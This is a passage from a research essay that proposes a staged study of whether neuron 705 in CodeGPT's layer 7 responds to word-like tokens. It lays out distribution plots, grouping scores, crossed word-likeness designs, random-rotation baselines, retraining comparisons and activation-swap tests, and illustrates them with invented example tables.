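Tests with controlled inputs need a candidate property, and such clusters could suggest some that no researcher would think of. Someone would have to cluster CodeGPT's vectors and calculate neuron 705's average value in each cluster. If the clusters with the highest averages had something in common, that would be a candidate. It would still need a separate test, because some pattern is likely to appear by chance among 350 clusters.

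Both versions mention modifying neurons to influence a model's predictions. Modifying neuron 705 could show whether CodeGPT uses it, but not how many properties the neuron tracks.

### Start with new code and full distributions

Nobody has run the study proposed below, although several of its parts have precedents. The steps go roughly from least to most demanding, and a clear failure at an early step would make the later ones unnecessary. CodeGPT is small, so everything except retraining should run on a single graphics card.

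The easiest step is to record 705's value for every token in new Python code and plot the distribution for each class. Unlike the five top words, the distributions would show how high the value is for a typical name, how much the classes overlap, and which tokens have the lowest values. If 705 is a switch that is strongly negative for numbers, these plots should be enough to show it.

The code in the 2023 study already comes from two sources, web development and machine learning, and producing a separate list for each would take minutes. A third source, such as command-line tools, would add a check that resampling can't replace.

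If 10,000 tokens come from 20 files, and neuron 705 responds to something about the file, such as whether it processes images, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 10,000. A researcher should therefore also calculate how much of the variance in the neuron's activation lies between files. If most of it does, the neuron responds to the context rather than the words.

The researcher also has to decide in advance which piece of a token to use when the tokenizer splits it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* uses the last piece of each word, which works for English nouns, but the last piece of a Python string may be a quotation mark. A safer approach would be to record every piece and report results for the first piece with letters, the last piece with letters and the average.

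The tokens before the word may matter too. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found MLP neurons that respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma, whatever the current token is. They found many of these by shifting all the labels by one position and repeating their tests. Doing the same for neuron 705 would show whether it responds to words or to whatever usually comes before them.

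### Which grouping of the classes fits best?

If neuron 705 is a text neuron, merging NAME, KEYWORD and STRING into one class should describe it better than any other grouping. A score for the neuron alone would test this better than a retrained probe. One could retrain the probe with two labels, text and NUMBER, and see whether 705 rises in the ranking, but its weight would still depend on all the other neurons.

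Gurnee and colleagues used a suitable score, the share of a neuron's variance that a yes-or-no label explains:

explained = 1 − [β × variance among labelled tokens + (1 − β) × variance among the others] / total variance

Here β is the fraction of tokens that have the label. Suppose that the four classes are equally common and that 705 has a mean of 1 for names, keywords and strings and −3 for numbers, with a variance of 1 within each class. The total variance is 4, and the possible groupings score as follows:

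| Grouping | How many like this | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| NAME, KEYWORD and STRING against NUMBER | 1 | 75% |
| NUMBER and one other class against the remaining two | 3 | 25% |
| NAME, KEYWORD or STRING alone against the rest | 3 | 8% |

"Text" wins clearly in this example, but it beats only six rivals. With k classes, there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide them into two groups. If every grouping were equally likely to come first by chance, the smallest possible p-value would be one divided by that number:

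| Classes | Two-way groupings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 31 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 511 | 0.002 |

With four classes, this test can therefore never give a significant result, however good the data are. Ten classes would be enough, such as variables, functions, class names, attributes, keywords, strings, whole numbers, other numbers, operators and brackets. The last four of these are not text, but only two of them are numbers, so "text" and "not a number" no longer cover the same tokens.

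Sharma and colleagues removed operators and brackets, among other tokens, because a probe can memorise them. Memorisation is less of a problem when averaging a single neuron's activations, because an average can't memorise anything. But Python has only a few dozen operators and brackets, so each average would rest on very few distinct tokens.

The p-values also rely on an assumption that is probably false. Numbers consist of digits, unlike most other tokens, so many directions in CodeGPT's vector space may separate numbers from everything else. "Text against NUMBER" could then win most often. A researcher should check how often it wins for random directions in layer 7.

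Some scores can't be used to find the right level of generality. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of dogs and cats but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" describes it exactly, while "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad. But every picture that activates the neuron fits both "pet" and "animal", so a score computed only from those pictures is perfect for both descriptions.

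A top-token list has the same weakness. All five words for 705 fit "text", but they fit "any Python token" equally well. For a perfect text neuron and four equally common classes, three scores would look like this:

| Description | Active tokens that fit it | Fitting tokens that are active | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAME | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any token | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

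Only the overlap score singles out "text". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by comparing correct labels with labels that were too narrow or too broad. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. The variance score is the square of the correlation with a yes-or-no label, so it should pass too, but squaring removes the sign, so a neuron with low activation on text would get the same score as one with high activation.

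Oikarinen and colleagues also advise scoring a description on data other than the data that suggested it, which is another reason to use new code. Even if "text" scored best, the neuron could still be responding to several unrelated features that together happen to cover names, keywords and strings.

### Cross word-likeness with class

The researcher has to vary word-likeness independently of token class to tell whether a neuron responds to one property or several. Both names and string contents can look like words (`image_ext`, `"severity"`) or not (`qzx_vrk`, `"0x3f"`).

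Here are invented averages for a neuron with one shared property:

| Class | Word-like | Not word-like | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAME | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| STRING | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| KEYWORD | 3.1 | no tokens | unknown |
| NUMBER | no tokens | 0.5 | unknown |

And here are invented averages for a neuron with unrelated features, which responds to word-like names, to strings of any kind and to keywords for some third reason:

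| Class | Word-like | Not word-like | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAME | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| STRING | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| KEYWORD | 3.1 | no tokens | unknown |
| NUMBER | no tokens | 0.5 | unknown |

The word-like columns are identical, so the two neurons could have the same top-token list. The neurons differ in the interaction (the difference for names minus the difference for strings), which is 0 for the neuron with a shared property and 2 for the neuron with unrelated features.

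Evidence for a shared property requires two differences that are clearly above zero and about equal. An interaction of zero is not enough, because a neuron that responds to everything except numbers would also produce one, with both differences at zero.

Showing that two differences are equal takes more data than showing that they aren't. Suppose individual tokens vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2. With n independent tokens in each of the four cells, the standard error of the interaction is 4/√n. At 100 tokens per cell, the 95 per cent margin is about ±0.8, which is too wide to conclude that the differences are equal when each is only 2. About 250 tokens per cell would reduce the margin to ±0.5.

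This design is weakest for keywords, because nearly all of them are English words and there are almost no non-word keywords to compare them with. A statistical model can't make up for the missing comparison. If it allows each class its own average, the average for KEYWORD can account for any value that `except` has, so the effect of word-likeness among keywords can't be estimated.

One partial solution is to compare the few keywords that aren't ordinary words with ones that are. `elif` and `else` make a good pair because both have four letters and introduce alternative branches, and `def` and `del` are other non-word candidates. There are too few such keywords for a proper test, so this would only be a check. The researcher could also hold the word constant and change its role, for example by putting `except` into a string, though this too is a partial solution. If neuron 705 responds to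 word-likeness, its value should stay high.

NUMBER has the opposite gap, but Python's hexadecimal numbers can partly fill it. `0xcafe` and `0xface` contain English words, while `0xc4f1` and `0xf4c3` are the same length and don't.

The tokens also have to match in their other properties. `"severity"` and `"0x3f"` illustrate the contrast, but they would be a bad pair in a real experiment because `"severity"` is twice as long. Frequency is harder to control, since `qzx_vrk` is rarer than almost any real name. The study could include non-words that are common in Python, such as `kwargs`, `ctx` and `idx`, and words that are rare in it, such as `ocelot` and `trellis`. If neuron 705 responds to frequency, it should respond more strongly to `kwargs` than to `ocelot`.

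*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports that its measure of word-form influence correlated only weakly with frequency (0.15) and not significantly with position. But that study compared real English words with each other, so it gives little reason to expect the same in a comparison that includes invented names. Each pair should also appear at the same place in the same program, because Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that depend on a token's position in the text, and others that respond differently to a word depending on whether a space precedes it.

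### A precedent with keywords

The closest precedent in code is Wilam's *CSP-Atlas* (2026), which studied a sparse eight-layer Python model released by OpenAI. Wilam, who also mapped the neurons of OpenCoder, wrote programs that use a construct, such as a `break` statement, and others that contain the same keyword in a different role. In the second group, `break` appeared inside a string, a comment, a longer identifier (`breakdown_count`), a dictionary key or a printed message.

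He then sorted the neurons into three groups: those consistently active only for the construct, only for the bare keyword, or for both. His "neurons" are coordinates of what a feed-forward block adds to the hidden state, so they are more like 705 than most MLP neurons are.

In layer 5, 30 per cent of the neurons for six simple statements, such as `break` and `import`, did not respond to the bare keyword. The share was 9 per cent for constructs that need more structure, such as `for`, and 3 per cent for built-in names such as `print`. With a much higher activation threshold, the shares were 62.5, 58 and 0 per cent, but the 62.5 per cent represents only 10 of 16 neurons across all six statements.

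A study of neuron 705 should change two parts of this design, starting with where it records activations. Wilam recorded them at the last token of each program rather than at the keyword. That is reasonable for a model that accumulates information across tokens, but it doesn't suit studying how one token affects the neuron.

Wilam also pooled the five other roles. At his strictest setting, a neuron counted as responding to the bare keyword only if it was active in at least 80 per cent of the programs containing it. If the five roles were equally common, a neuron that responded to the keyword in both kinds of string but nowhere else would be active in only 40 per cent of them, and would count as not responding. For a text neuron, this difference between roles is the main result, so each role needs its own average. Wilam notes that he didn't test whether the model uses the neurons he found.

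### Try a class that played no part in the choice

A shared property should apply to classes that nobody used to find it, and comments are the best candidate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold that separates names from numbers as well as possible, without looking at any other class.
2. Check how many keywords and strings lie above it.
3. Apply the same threshold to words in comments, and to tokens in comments that aren't words, such as a row of dashes.
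4. Apply it to operators.

Suppose neuron 705 activates above the threshold on 90 per cent of names and 10 per cent of numbers. If it responds to text, it should also do so on roughly 90 per cent of the words in comments, but on few dashes or operators. If it responds to anything except numbers, it should activate above the threshold on dashes and operators too. If it responds to unrelated features, it would activate above the threshold on only some of the words in comments.

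Using only two classes to set the threshold prevents the researcher from adjusting it until the result looks right, but neuron 705 could still pass the test without being unusual. CodeGPT probably represents the word "severity" similarly in a name and in a comment, so many directions that separate names from numbers may also separate words in comments from dashes. The study should therefore compare neuron 705 with random directions that separate names from numbers about as well.

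Failure would also be ambiguous, because many of the code neurons in the sparse-probing study were inactive inside comments. Neuron 705 might track words, but only in executable code. Docstrings, the descriptions programmers put inside functions, would be a useful second test because they contain ordinary English but Python treats them as strings.

### Compare 705 with other directions and other models

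An arbitrary choice of axes is still the default explanation for 705, so every result needs a comparison with random directions. A researcher can rotate the layer 7 vectors at random, repeat the crossed design for the new coordinates, and do this 99 times. This takes very little compute because CodeGPT doesn't have to run again.

A fair test would compare neuron 705 with the best of the 768 coordinates in each rotated layer. Comparing it with one random direction per rotation would be too lenient, because 705 was selected from thousands of neurons. Testing on new code would remove the luck of the original sample but not the effect of this selection, since even among arbitrary directions, the best one really is better than average.

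A follow-up study could also subtract, within each class, the average vector of the tokens that don't look like words from the average vector of those that do. If the resulting vectors for names and strings point in similar directions, CodeGPT represents word-likeness in the same way for both. The cosine between that direction and the axis of neuron 705 then measures how closely the two align.

For a random direction, the largest of the 768 cosines with the axes is about 0.12. A value of 0.5 for 705 would therefore be remarkable, while 0.1 would mean that 705 is at best one of many neurons with a small share in the property. (Each coordinate should first have the same variance, or the few very large ones will dominate.)

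Retraining takes the most compute, so it makes sense to do it last. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 small models trained from different random starting points. For each MLP neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the correlation that a random rotation would give. Only 4.2 per cent of the neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. In a larger GPT-2, the figure was 1.2 per cent.

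Finding no counterpart to 705 in a retrained model would mean very little, because even among MLP neurons about 96 per cent have no close counterpart, but finding one would be much stronger evidence. A researcher could continue training each of the same five models on Python, as CodeGPT's developers did with the original GPT-2. The resulting models would not inherit the same axes from a common starting model.

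The index 705 would have no special meaning in these models, so the study would look for any coordinate that passes both the crossed design and the test on comments. If every model has one, training seems to favour such a neuron. If each model has a direction for word-likeness but spreads it over many coordinates, the property is real, but 705's apparent connection to it comes from how CodeGPT's axes happen to be oriented.

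### Swap the neuron's value between classes

Everything up to this point describes what 705 responds to, not whether CodeGPT uses it. To test its use, the researcher runs the model on a program that contains `except` and replaces 705's value at that token with the value it had for `severity` in another program. All the other neurons in the layer keep their values. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the model's prediction changes:

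D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p′(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability of w as the next token before the swap, and p′(w) is its probability afterwards. D is 0 if the prediction stays the same.

If neuron 705 only indicates that a token looks like a word, this swap should have less effect than one between `severity` and `sv`. But the neuron's value is a single number with no record of where it came from, so swapping two similar values changes almost nothing, however the model uses them.

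A more informative study would make the same change at tokens of different classes. For example, it could lower neuron 705's activation from 3 to 1 at a name, a keyword and a string, then compare which units in later layers respond. If the same units respond in the same direction, the model uses the neuron the same way for all three. Some agreement is inevitable in layer 8, because the weights applied to the neuron's output are the same for every token. Differences between the classes can appear only after the nonlinear steps, so the comparison should be made there.

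The output could also change for reasons unrelated to word-likeness. The model rescales each vector by the spread of its values before passing it to a layer, so changing one large coordinate also changes the rescaled values of all the others. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that affects the output mainly through this rescaling. Fixing its activation at a high value made the next-token probabilities more even but left their order mostly unchanged.

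They compared that neuron with 20 random ones, and a test of 705 needs a similar baseline. The researcher could make changes of the same size in 20 other coordinates of layer 7 with similar variance. If those changes affect the output just as much, the swap shows only that CodeGPT is sensitive to disturbances. If changing 705 has no effect, other coordinates may carry the same information, which is likely in a model as redundant as CodeGPT.

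### What each result would mean

Researchers should record the thresholds for "equal", "higher" and "no effect" before anyone looks at the data. The table matches the possible results to the six explanations. Several results would be consistent with more than one explanation.

| Result | Explanation it favours | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| On new code, 705 has no consistent link to any class or word form | Noise | It may respond to something too rare to occur in the new code |
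| High for everything except numbers, including `qzx_vrk`, dashes and operators | Switch | Whether the model uses the high values or only the low ones |
| Higher for word-like names and strings by the same amount, also high for words in comments, and better than the best rotated coordinates | One abstract property | Two separate features might both depend on word-likeness |
| The difference disappears after matching for length, frequency and leading space | One surface property | Which of the three it is, until someone varies them separately |
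| Word-likeness matters in one class only, and 705 beats the best rotated coordinates | Superposition of a few unrelated features | They may share a property that nobody tested |
| The best rotated coordinates do as well as 705 | Arbitrary choice of axes | The model may still represent word-likeness along another direction |
| Equal differences for names and strings, but low values for words in comments | None clearly | A property limited to executable code, or two features with similar effects |
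| Passes every test of what it responds to, but swaps have no effect | One property, which the model may not use | Other neurons may compensate for the change |
| Names and strings behave alike, but `elif` and `else` don't differ | None clearly | `except` may be in the list for a separate reason, or one pair of keywords may be too little evidence |
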